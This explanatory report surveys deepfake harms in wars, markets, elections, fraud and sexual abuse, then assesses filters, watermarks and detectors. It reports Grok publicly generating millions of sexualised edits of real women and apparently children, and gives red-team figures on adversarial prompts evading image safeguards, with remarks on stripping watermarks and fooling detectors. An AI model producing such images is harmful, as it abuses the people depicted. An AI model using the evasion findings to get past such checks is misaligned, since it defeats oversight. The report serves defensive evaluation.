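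In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on the television channel Ukraine 24 in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to surrender. Few people seem to have believed it, and no soldiers are known to have laid down their arms because of it. But the video was crude, the Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky published a real video in reply the same day. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a good fake appeared without warning while its subject was out of contact.

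Hijacked channels can make a fake more credible. In June 2023, broadcasters in Russian regions near Ukraine carried a fake emergency address in which Putin announced a general mobilisation. The Kremlin said the same day that the address was fake and blamed hackers. When a fake is sent privately, the public can't help debunk it because they don't see it. In July 2025, someone used a cloned voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to contact foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. According to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, the messages drew a few responses before security staff exposed them.

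The best-known effect on a market came on May 22, 2023, when a picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account that shared it had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, roughly $100 billion in market value, and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said there had been no explosion.

Plain text has moved the stock market more than fake images have. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% in a few minutes and then recovered. The account's reputation evidently mattered more than a picture would have.

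### The India-Pakistan and Iran wars

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. In one fake video, a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people viewed it. Fact-checkers exposed it within a day or so, but several Indian news outlets had already repeated it. An article from the Lowy Institute describes two nuclear rivals watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths". Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) argues that one well-timed fake could push either side into an escalation it could not reverse.

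There is no public evidence that a fake changed either army's decisions. The fighting ended after the two countries' heads of military operations spoke by telephone. Dumbacher recommends better crisis lines to allow such direct contact, and points out that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing.

Fakes were far more common in the war on Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026. Copeland reported in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge* that during the first week or so, BBC Verify found AI-made videos and satellite images with hundreds of millions of views in total. One showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames. Many people who posted these clips wanted advertising money, and X responded by suspending payments to users who posted unlabeled AI-made war videos.

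The most widely discussed satellite fake came from the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) traced the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a naval base in Bahrain. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026) reported that the same cars were parked in the same places in both pictures. The image drew millions of views, and debunking articles were still appearing a month later. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, so anyone who searched for confirmation could find genuine pictures of damage there.

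*Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (Thompson, 2026) examined a separate fake that appeared on March 3. An attack on an early-warning radar is especially alarming because it could be the start of a larger one. The Americans who run the radar would have known at once whether it was working, but other nuclear powers, allies and traders would not. Commercial satellite companies had also restricted access to detailed images of the region, so outsiders had fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

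Such images became even easier to make on July 30, when Google Earth added a tool that could alter its satellite pictures. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda describes using the tool to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google withdrew the tool the next day. Korda thinks such images are unlikely by themselves to start a war or influence targeting, and worries more about mass panic and their effect on public opinion.

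The closest thing to a real test of Dumbacher's argument is an incident President Donald Trump recalls in *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026). After seeing footage that showed the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire, he telephoned a general and said, "It looks like it's burning down." The general answered that nobody had fired a bullet at it. Stone (2026), in *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, took this as evidence that the president had believed the footage. But by his own account, Trump's first reaction was to check, and there is no sign that he gave any orders because of the footage.

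Trump blamed AI for the footage, but he may have seen older footage. PolitiFact (2026) rated claims about carrier videos false on March 2, a day after they appeared, and its sources include a fact-check that traced one such clip to an old video game. The general's answer was also unusually easy to get, because the United States can ask its own crew whether their ship is on fire. It could not confirm in the same way whether a Chinese missile brigade was preparing to launch.

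Analysts can't discard everything synthetic, because governments use AI openly. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a video on the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in which he addressed Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The picture was real, but AI generated the voice. If a detector had correctly flagged the voice, an analyst could not have concluded from that whether the message was official.

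When Israel warned residents of Tehran to evacuate in June 2025, doubting true information may have been more dangerous to civilians than believing fakes. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes vague warnings, some sent at night during an internet blackout, that circulated alongside AI-made emergency alerts. People had to guess whether a warning was a trick or a sign of real bombs. The paper doesn't count deaths from ignored warnings, and decades of official lies had already made Iranians suspicious, so AI's share of the harm is unknown.

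In 2026 some opponents of the Iranian government dismissed a genuine photograph of graves as AI-made. Iranian authorities had dug the graves for victims of a strike on a school in Minab that killed around 170 people. Iran's own fakes made such denials easier. Tuquero (2026) reports that an Iranian embassy had illustrated the same attack with an AI-made picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. Cai (2026) reports that Trump accused Western media, without evidence, of coordinating with Iran to spread AI-made "fake news".

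### Rumours and bank runs

A bank run is unusual among panics because it can be sensible to join one without believing the rumour that started it. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. A customer who knows that a video of the chief executive is fake may still expect others to believe it and withdraw their money. If $q$ is the chance that the bank fails, $L$ is the share of savings the customer would then lose, and $c$ is the cost of moving the money, it makes sense to withdraw when

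$$qL > c$$

A customer who would lose 20% of an uninsured deposit if the bank failed, and for whom moving it costs 0.5%, has reason to withdraw once the chance of failure reaches 2.5%. Debunking therefore has to convince customers that other customers have seen the correction too. Deposit insurance works better because it brings the potential loss close to zero for most households.

In early 2025, the British campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to produce fake headlines and memes suggesting that a bank's customers could lose their money, then surveyed 500 British bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such content, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers estimated that £10 spent on social media advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

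That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes that people would do what they say in a survey. Real bank runs also suggest that spreading a rumour takes very little technology. In 2019 false WhatsApp messages led customers of Metro Bank in London to queue for their valuables and savings. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023 without any deepfake. They had good reason to, since the bank had made large losses and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured.

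A fake image or video can probably hasten a weak bank's collapse more easily than it can ruin a sound bank. Central banks can lend to a sound bank overnight, and governments can guarantee deposits, as the American authorities did after Silicon Valley Bank failed. A panic could do damage on a national scale, but only if many banks were already weak.

### A calculation with invented probabilities

For nuclear war, the harm would be so large that even a very small probability matters. Expected deaths per year are the product of the chances of each step, multiplied by the number of deaths $D$:

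$$E = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times D$$

Each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened. All the percentages in the table are guesses, and $D$ is 50 million throughout.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis between nuclear powers occurs in a given year | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| A convincing fake about it reaches the leaders | 10% | 50% | 80% |
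| They still believe it when they have to decide | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| They order an attack that they would not otherwise have ordered | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| The fighting turns nuclear | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Chance per year** | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 250 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2 | 2,500 | 200,000 |

The middle guesses imply an average of 2,500 deaths a year, all from an event expected once in 20,000 years. The low and high guesses for each input differ by at most a factor of 20, but the results differ by a factor of 100,000, so people could use defensible numbers to call the risk either negligible or intolerable.

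The totals also include expected deaths from deceptions that would have succeeded without AI. If old footage or a video-game clip would have deceived the same leaders four times out of five, AI adds only a fifth of the total, or 500 expected deaths a year in the middle column.

The total should also be corrected upward because the steps are likely to go wrong together. Suppose leaders stay calm in nine crises out of ten, with a 2% chance of believing the fake and a 5% chance of attacking if they do. In the tenth, they are frightened and exhausted, and those chances rise to 32% and 55%. The averages are 5% and 10%, as in the middle column, and multiplying them gives 0.5%. But the correct chance that leaders believe the fake and then attack is 1.85%, nearly four times as high.

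### Whether quick debunking is reassuring

So far, no fake is known to have caused a war or brought down a sound bank, and most of the well-known ones were exposed within hours or days. Sceptics can reasonably see this as resilience, since Ukraine prepared its public, traders bought back their shares, and a president telephoned a general. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* adds that AI could sometimes make a crisis more stable. Satellite companies can also disprove fakes. Chopra reports that Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were false.

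However, the record is too short to rule out a rare disaster. Even if each incident carried a 39% risk of disaster, six incidents would still have a 5% chance of all passing safely. In the middle column, a fake that reaches leaders during a crisis leads to nuclear war about once in 2,000 cases. It would take roughly 6,000 such cases without a nuclear war to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. Even in the high column, a fake causes an attack only about once in 50 years, so a few quiet years are only weak evidence against that estimate.

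Past cases are better evidence of whether leaders keep believing a fake. They suggest that fakes are exposed quickly when an official can contact the supposed target, and more slowly when communications are down or the target belongs to an enemy. This is a reason to guess lower for a faked burning American ship than for a faked Chinese missile launch.

Near misses would be better evidence, since they must be far more common than disasters. Governments could record each fake that reached a senior official, how long the official believed it, who corrected it and what orders went out in the meantime. Such cases now come to light mostly by chance, as when Trump mentioned his call to the general at a board meeting of an arts centre.

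## Recorded harm in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

People use generative media against voters, bank customers, women and children every day, though fakes rarely reach a head of government. Several organisations track this misuse, but they count different things, such as advertisements, dollars, complaints and files, and few can measure the resulting harm.

### The elections of 2024 and 2025

The best-known audit of AI use in the 2024 elections is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves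 from their government.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI in the 39 deceptive cases, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which documented falsehoods about the American election, found "cheap fakes" made with older methods, such as slowed-down speeches and misleading cuts, seven times as often as AI-made content.

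So people who set out to deceive in 2024 mostly didn't need AI. But the price of one fake matters less to someone who wants 500 versions by the next morning, and a database of known fakes omits undetected ones. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may have gaps, but point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Their analysis also leaves out the liar's dividend, which they consider a real danger.

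The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, studied that year's British, French and EU campaigns and identified 27 AI-made items that had gone viral. VICE reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that December over suspected covert promotion of a candidate on TikTok, not over deepfakes. This fits the argument that how content is distributed matters more than how it is produced.

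NPR (2024) quoted a gloomier view, that AI content had polluted the information people rely on until some "just started to give up". This is hard to test, because a database of fakes doesn't record who has stopped following politics. NPR also described a video by the Indonesian party Golkar in which an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Few viewers can have thought he was alive, so an audit would probably class the video as not deceptive, even though it may have made his dictatorship look more respectable.

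*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive fakes were rare. Influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote somebody, because a hidden attack could get them sued or ruin their reputation. If that's right, the low numbers in 2024 were partly due to deterrence, which has less effect on anonymous or foreign forgers.

Several widely discussed fakes in 2025 did not stop their targets from winning. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three Republican-endorsed men lost after posting AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. Andrew Cuomo used AI-made advertisements against Zohran Mamdani in the race for mayor of New York, but Mamdani won. In Ireland, a few days before Catherine Connolly easily won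 the presidential election, a fake news bulletin announced that she had withdrawn.

Nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the fakes, and journalists pick striking cases to report. The fakes may even have helped their targets. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the candidate they are meant to help.

### The 2026 midterms

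The American midterms of November 2026 were a much bigger test, because campaigns were by then using AI openly. PolitiFact describes six advertisements that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past him. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions an advertisement that showed another Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11".

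The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept the main count. It started with 33 advertisements in May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*) and published an update in September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Xinhua gives the project's October figures. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites the journalism institute Poynter for the total after the vote.

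| Count published | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share of advertisements from the Republican side | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | Not given | Not given |
| After the vote | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

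Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. The share without a disclaimer therefore seems to have grown as the number of ads increased.

The Wesleyan researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having their own staff look for AI visuals. They took the spending figure for each one from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising. They are sure they missed some, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI.

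The dollar figures can also overstate the use of AI. They include advertisements that AI only "enhanced", and they count what campaigns paid to show the whole advertisement, however little of it was synthetic. The final total was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which was only $50,000. AdImpact forecast in 2025 that all political advertising for the midterms would cost about $10.8 billion, so advertisements made or enhanced with AI would account for less than 2% of spending.

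None of this measures the effect on votes, and an advertisement seen by millions may or may not change a result. Suppose one reaches three million voters and persuades one in 500 of them to switch sides. Those 6,000 people would move the margin by 12,000 votes, because each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That would reverse a result decided by 10,000 votes but not one decided by 200,000.

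Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the vote that the advertisements had not worked. The side that bought about 90% of them lost heavily, and Talarico won although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The result makes a large, general advantage from AI advertising very unlikely. It can't rule out a small one, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and some Republicans may have lost by less than they would have without the advertisements. A party could test for one by running an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen television markets and a conventional version in the rest.

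Steven Adler's warning that people had declared victory too early over AI and elections looks somewhat weaker after the November midterms. Current AI tools were widely used, and so far there is no sign that they decided a major race. But they were used mostly for paid, openly partisan advertisements, which voters already discount, so the midterms were a weaker test of what a secret fake could do on the eve of a close vote.

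They also can't show how the advertisements affected trust. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford argues that AI is worsening an existing decline in trust, as fewer Americans rely on elite institutions to sort truth from falsehood. An election result would not reveal that damage, because people who trust nobody can still vote.

### The Arup theft

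In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message requesting a secret transaction. It seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, but the employee suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call where every other participant was a fake that looked and sounded like the financial officer or a colleague.

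The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police said the thieves had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. The thieves had the employee give a short introduction, issued their instructions and ended the call, which left little chance for awkward questions. They followed up with messages.

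Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said its finances and operations were unaffected. The loss was about 1% of its annual revenue, which was more than £2 billion.

The video's role in the Arup fraud is unusually clear because the written message had already made the employee suspicious. But thieves had stolen similar sums without AI. In the mid-2010s a gang took an estimated €55 million from wealthy victims by impersonating France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, partly through video calls with a man in a silicone mask. Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, lost $46.7 million in 2015 to thieves who impersonated people in messages to its finance department. Generative video lets many more criminals attempt impersonation on video calls, and lets them fake a whole meeting of colleagues.

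### How much fraud involves synthetic video

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of almost $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, a little over 4% of total reported losses.

Not all of that 4% is video. Fraudsters can use AI to write love letters, clone a grandson's voice, invent a profile picture or put a celebrity in an investment advertisement, and the FBI's total doesn't separate these by medium. Synthetic video's share of the losses in those complaints must be lower than the AI share, but nobody can tell by how much. However, the AI share may itself be an undercount, because victims who never realised that a face was synthetic would have had no reason to mention AI.

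Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, and Britain's banking trade body, UK Finance, counted £1.17 billion stolen that year. Neither headline figure separates out fraud that used synthetic video. Adding the Commission's figure to the other American total could count the same loss twice, because one victim can complain to both agencies.

Underreporting is probably a much larger problem than double counting. People reported about $10 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2023, but the agency's upper estimate of actual losses was about $158 billion. If AI was involved in the same 4% of that, the loss would be roughly $7 billion a year, which is a large sum but only about 0.02% of US economic output. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and agencies.

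Estimates from companies need more care. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. This forecast covers fraud in general, but it is easy to misquote as a forecast of deepfake losses. The 2023 figure is almost as large as the FBI's total for all internet crime that year, $12.5 billion, so it is very unlikely to include only fraud that used AI.

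CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* repeats a claim by Doppel, a security company, that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Random guessing would identify about half of them. The figure may describe people who notice a fake unprompted, or who pass a demanding test, but it isn't much use without the method. Doppel sells protection against impersonation, so it benefits when customers are worried.

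### Counts of child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most extreme category under British law. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the foundation's figure of a 26,362% rise and quotes its statement that the videos often include "real and recognisable child victims".

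The percentage is so large mainly because the count started at 13. The absolute number is more informative, and it is serious in itself. It is a minimum, because it covers only videos that the charity's analysts found and assessed. Better searching could explain part of the increase. But the increase is very likely real, because analysts are unlikely to have overlooked thousands of such videos in 2024, and video generators became realistic during the same period.

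Neither number is a count of children, because one child's face can appear in dozens of videos and a single video can combine several children. Material can also cause harm without showing a recognisable face. Offenders can use wholly synthetic material to groom a child, and investigators may spend days looking for a victim who doesn't exist.

The rise in American reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI is a poor measure of the growth in synthetic abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 such reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these cover grooming guides and "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, as well as AI-made abuse images. In 2025 the count passed a million, but Amazon filed the vast majority of the reports after scanning data it had collected for training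 AI. Most of that material was already known to investigators, so AI had not made it.

Adult victims appear in official counts even less often. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. A person who tried five of those sites may count five times, and a visitor who made 50 images counts once per site. The figure is good evidence of demand, but it can't be converted into a number of victims. Most victims are women and girls, and many may never learn that the images exist.

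### Grok in January 2026

The largest known episode involved a closed-weight model on a major social network. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman herself.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It used AI to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted, then scaled up the result. The New York Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

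The campaign group is not neutral, since X sued it in 2023 and lost, but its method was reasonable for both adults and children. The estimate for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. More importantly, the group examined the images but not the requests that produced them. Some of the 3 million images may show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist, so the total is not a count of victims.

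X restricted image editing to paying subscribers on January 9, which the British government called insulting to victims. Five days later the company said it would block edits that put real people into revealing clothes, for subscribers as well. By then governments had started to act:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access within about a month, after assurances from the company.
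- Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and ordered xAI two days later to stop producing the material.
- The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26. One of its questions was whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before releasing them.

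The United States Senate also passed a bill that month to let victims of such images sue the people who make them. Regulators responded quickly by their standards, but Grok had produced most of the 3 million images before any of these investigations began.

### What a better record would need

All these records lack a comparison with what would have happened without the tools. Some of the people who used Grok would otherwise have used a nudify app, and some of Arup's attackers would have tried another email, but others would have done nothing. The marginal risk of generative media depends on how many would have done nothing, which can't be calculated from the totals.

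Researchers could better estimate how much these tools add to abuse by studying sudden changes in access. Grok became unavailable in Malaysia and Indonesia on known dates while remaining available in neighbouring countries. If complaints about sexual deepfakes fell in those two countries but not in their neighbours, that would suggest that Grok had added to the abuse. If complaints stayed level, users had probably switched to another tool. This comparison would be better evidence than another percentage increase, although it would miss victims who never complain, and people can get round a national block.

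Police complaint forms could ask fraud victims whether they saw a moving face and whether they would have paid without seeing it. Victims can't always answer the second question accurately, though the Arup employee probably could have.

### Whether the totals add up to catastrophe

The recorded effects on elections and fraud fall well short of catastrophe when judged by their size, speed and reversibility. No country is known to have lost its ability to govern itself because of a deepfake, and AI-linked fraud is a small share of the total fraud losses that large economies already absorb. Sexual abuse comes closer to catastrophe because it can harm very large numbers of people within days, but the response to Grok showed that the institutions around the victims still work.

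Leaving mass abuse outside the definition of catastrophe doesn't settle how much attention it should get. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and governments regulate cars, drivers and alcohol without calling traffic a catastrophe. Mass abuse is happening now, it has identifiable victims, and there are known ways to respond, whereas calculations of the risk of nuclear war in a deepfake crisis rest on invented probabilities. A government with a limited budget could sensibly spend more on tackling the abuse even if it took the nuclear risk seriously, because it can be much more confident that the money will help somebody.

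However, calling a risk "catastrophic" has practical consequences inside AI companies, because their strongest safety promises cover only the dangers in their frameworks. Sexual images usually come under content rules, which staff can change after launch. xAI had a framework for malicious use and loss of control when X gave its users a tool that would undress strangers in images. A company that prepares carefully for engineered viruses may think it has dealt with safety, and people who work on abuse have good reason to resent that.

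The Grok episode only partly supports this complaint. Governments blocked the chatbot and regulators opened investigations under laws on online safety, consumer protection and indecent material, which apply whether or not a harm is catastrophic. If the definition of catastrophic risk were widened to include every widespread harm, it would also no longer help a company decide what should stop a release. It would be simpler to require tests for mass sexual abuse before launch, as a category of its own, and to delay the product if the results are bad. Testers could have found the problem with Grok without the expertise that bioweapons tests require, by giving it a photograph of a person and asking it to show them in a bikini.

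People used a new function to make millions of abusive images less than two weeks after its launch, and the number of AI-made abuse videos rose from 13 to 3,440 in a year. Some people instead see these totals as an early warning of larger harms. They argue that a company that can misjudge such a predictable harm could also release a model that draws usable instructions for a weapon, and learn of the mistake only after people had saved the pictures.

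This argument is right about how quickly a tool can spread, but the consequences do not always spread as fast. A sexual deepfake does harm as soon as somebody sees it, even if nobody believes it is real. Making one takes no skill, and many people want to. A diagram of a toxin harms nobody until one of the few people with violent intentions also succeeds in the laboratory, and a fake missile launch has to deceive officials who can check it.

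But the few users who would carry out an attack matter more when the number of outputs is very large. If one request in a million came from somebody willing and able to carry one out, 3 million dangerous diagrams would reach three such people. Nobody knows the rate, and it may be far lower. X could switch off Grok's image editing once the abuse became a scandal, but it could not retrieve the images people had already downloaded. The same would be true of the diagrams.

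## How well filters, watermarks and detectors limit misuse

A company that hosts a model can try to stop abuse before anyone downloads a picture. OpenAI first uses classifiers to remove some harmful material, such as sexual images of children, from the training data, so the model has less of it to imitate. It then checks the prompt, uploaded photographs and the finished picture, and finally suspends some accounts for repeated misuse. For Images 2.5, it also checks an uploaded photograph and the instruction together, because a colleague's holiday photo and a request for different clothes can each look harmless alone.

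Video needs more checks than images. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how the company examined several frames of each clip and a transcript of its speech. Sora users could also animate photographs of friends after confirming that the friends had consented, but this rule does little to stop users who are willing to lie.

### What OpenAI's filters missed

In April 2026 OpenAI tested the checks on Images 2.0 with prompts written to break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the pictures that broke the rules its checks would have caught.

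| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad pictures the image check caught | 598 | 357 |
| Extra ones only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Bad pictures both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of bad pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

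In instant mode, the checks caught 658 of the 685 bad pictures. The other 27 got through, which is 0.9% of all prompts. The rate was almost the same in thinking mode, which often turned a bad request into a harmless picture. This left fewer bad pictures for the checks to catch, but they missed one in eight of them. The remaining cases were probably harder. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced so few bad pictures.

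Two checks are most useful together if they fail on different pictures. In instant mode the prompt check missed 156 of the bad pictures and the image check missed 87. If their mistakes were unrelated, the number that both missed would be about

$$685 \times \frac{156}{685} \times \frac{87}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, so the second check added nearly as much as it could have.

These figures describe single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of getting at least one bad picture. In practice, some prompts almost never work and others work often, so a persistent user may do better or worse. Suspending accounts is the safeguard that limits repeated attempts, although a suspended user can try to open another account.

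In September, OpenAI reported that adversarial prompts got an unsafe picture past the safeguards 1.09% of the time for one version of Images 2.5 and 1.41% for the other. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.9% reported for Images 2.0 in April. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in the September test, nearly twice its April figure, so the two tests can't be measuring the same thing. In April, OpenAI counted the unsafe pictures that its checks would have missed, while in September it sorted each prompt by whether it ended in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The prompts and the safeguards' settings may have changed too.

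The only fair comparison is within September, where the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% was not statistically significant. Some categories are also very small. The rate for extremism fell from 2.56% to zero, but the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, which would make the fall a difference of one image.

Neither test measured how many harmless requests the filters refuse, so a filter that refused everything would have scored perfectly. OpenAI also tested its biological check on Images 2.0 with 772 images, but reported only that it performed about as well as the equivalent check for text.

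Filters can't do much about requests that break no rule. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, asked four commercial video services for realistic clips of people talking to a camera or in a studio. The services rejected six requests and produced 794 clips. They had little reason to refuse because the prompts described ordinary scenes, but a forger can request the same clip and add a false caption.

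### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

If a fake gets past the filters, provenance tools may still show where it came from. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the coalition that runs it. The generator writes a record of how it made the file, adds a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and signs both with the kind of cryptographic signature Andreessen recommends. A Washington Post article excerpted by the AI Incident Database lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press among the coalition's hundreds of members.

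The signature protects the record from tampering but not from removal. The record is attached to the file and isn't part of the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it, and a platform may discard it when compressing an upload.

In Google DeepMind's SynthID, one neural network marks an image with pixel changes too small for people to see, and another detects the pattern later. The watermark survives much ordinary editing, but *SynthID-Image* (2025) states that resisting every kind of attack would reduce performance or make the watermark more visible. SynthID's designers mainly wanted to make removal impractical at scale for people outside the company. They regard a determined attacker with access to the system's inner workings as a harder problem.

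Watermarks can also cause genuine images to be mistaken for AI-made ones. If someone managed to copy a watermark onto a real photograph, a detector would identify the photograph as AI-made, and a politician it incriminated could cite that result to support a denial. SynthID's designers therefore try to tie each watermark to the image it marks.

Adoption has grown, and OpenAI now uses SynthID alongside C2PA. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners too. But neither method helps with unmarked material already in circulation or with generators whose makers decline to take part (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026, *VendorBench-100*).

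### Detection software on new generators

Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake clip as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%.

Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 generated ones. The detectors had scored between 76% and 94% on an older collection of deepfakes, but scored between 44% and 70% on the new clips. One scored only 34.5% on clips from commercial generators, meaning it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so fully synthetic scenes were a hard test for them.

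Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for a sudden crisis in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*. They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to create fake continuations. Seven traditional detectors averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. Language models trained to spot AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media.

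Newer detectors do better. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) describes a way to look for traces, over time, of the step in which a video generator decompresses its output into frames. The detector CaDet averaged 83.0% on seven recent generators, including the four commercial ones that Shykula and colleagues used. If its scores for real and fake clips follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to about 75% accuracy. In a feed where one clip in ten is fake, three-quarters of the clips it flagged would then be real, so it could help people choose which clips to investigate, but a flag alone would not establish that a clip is fake.

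Detectors give mixed results on still images. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools. The tools were good at recognising simple fakes and real photographs, but most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most also classified as real an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

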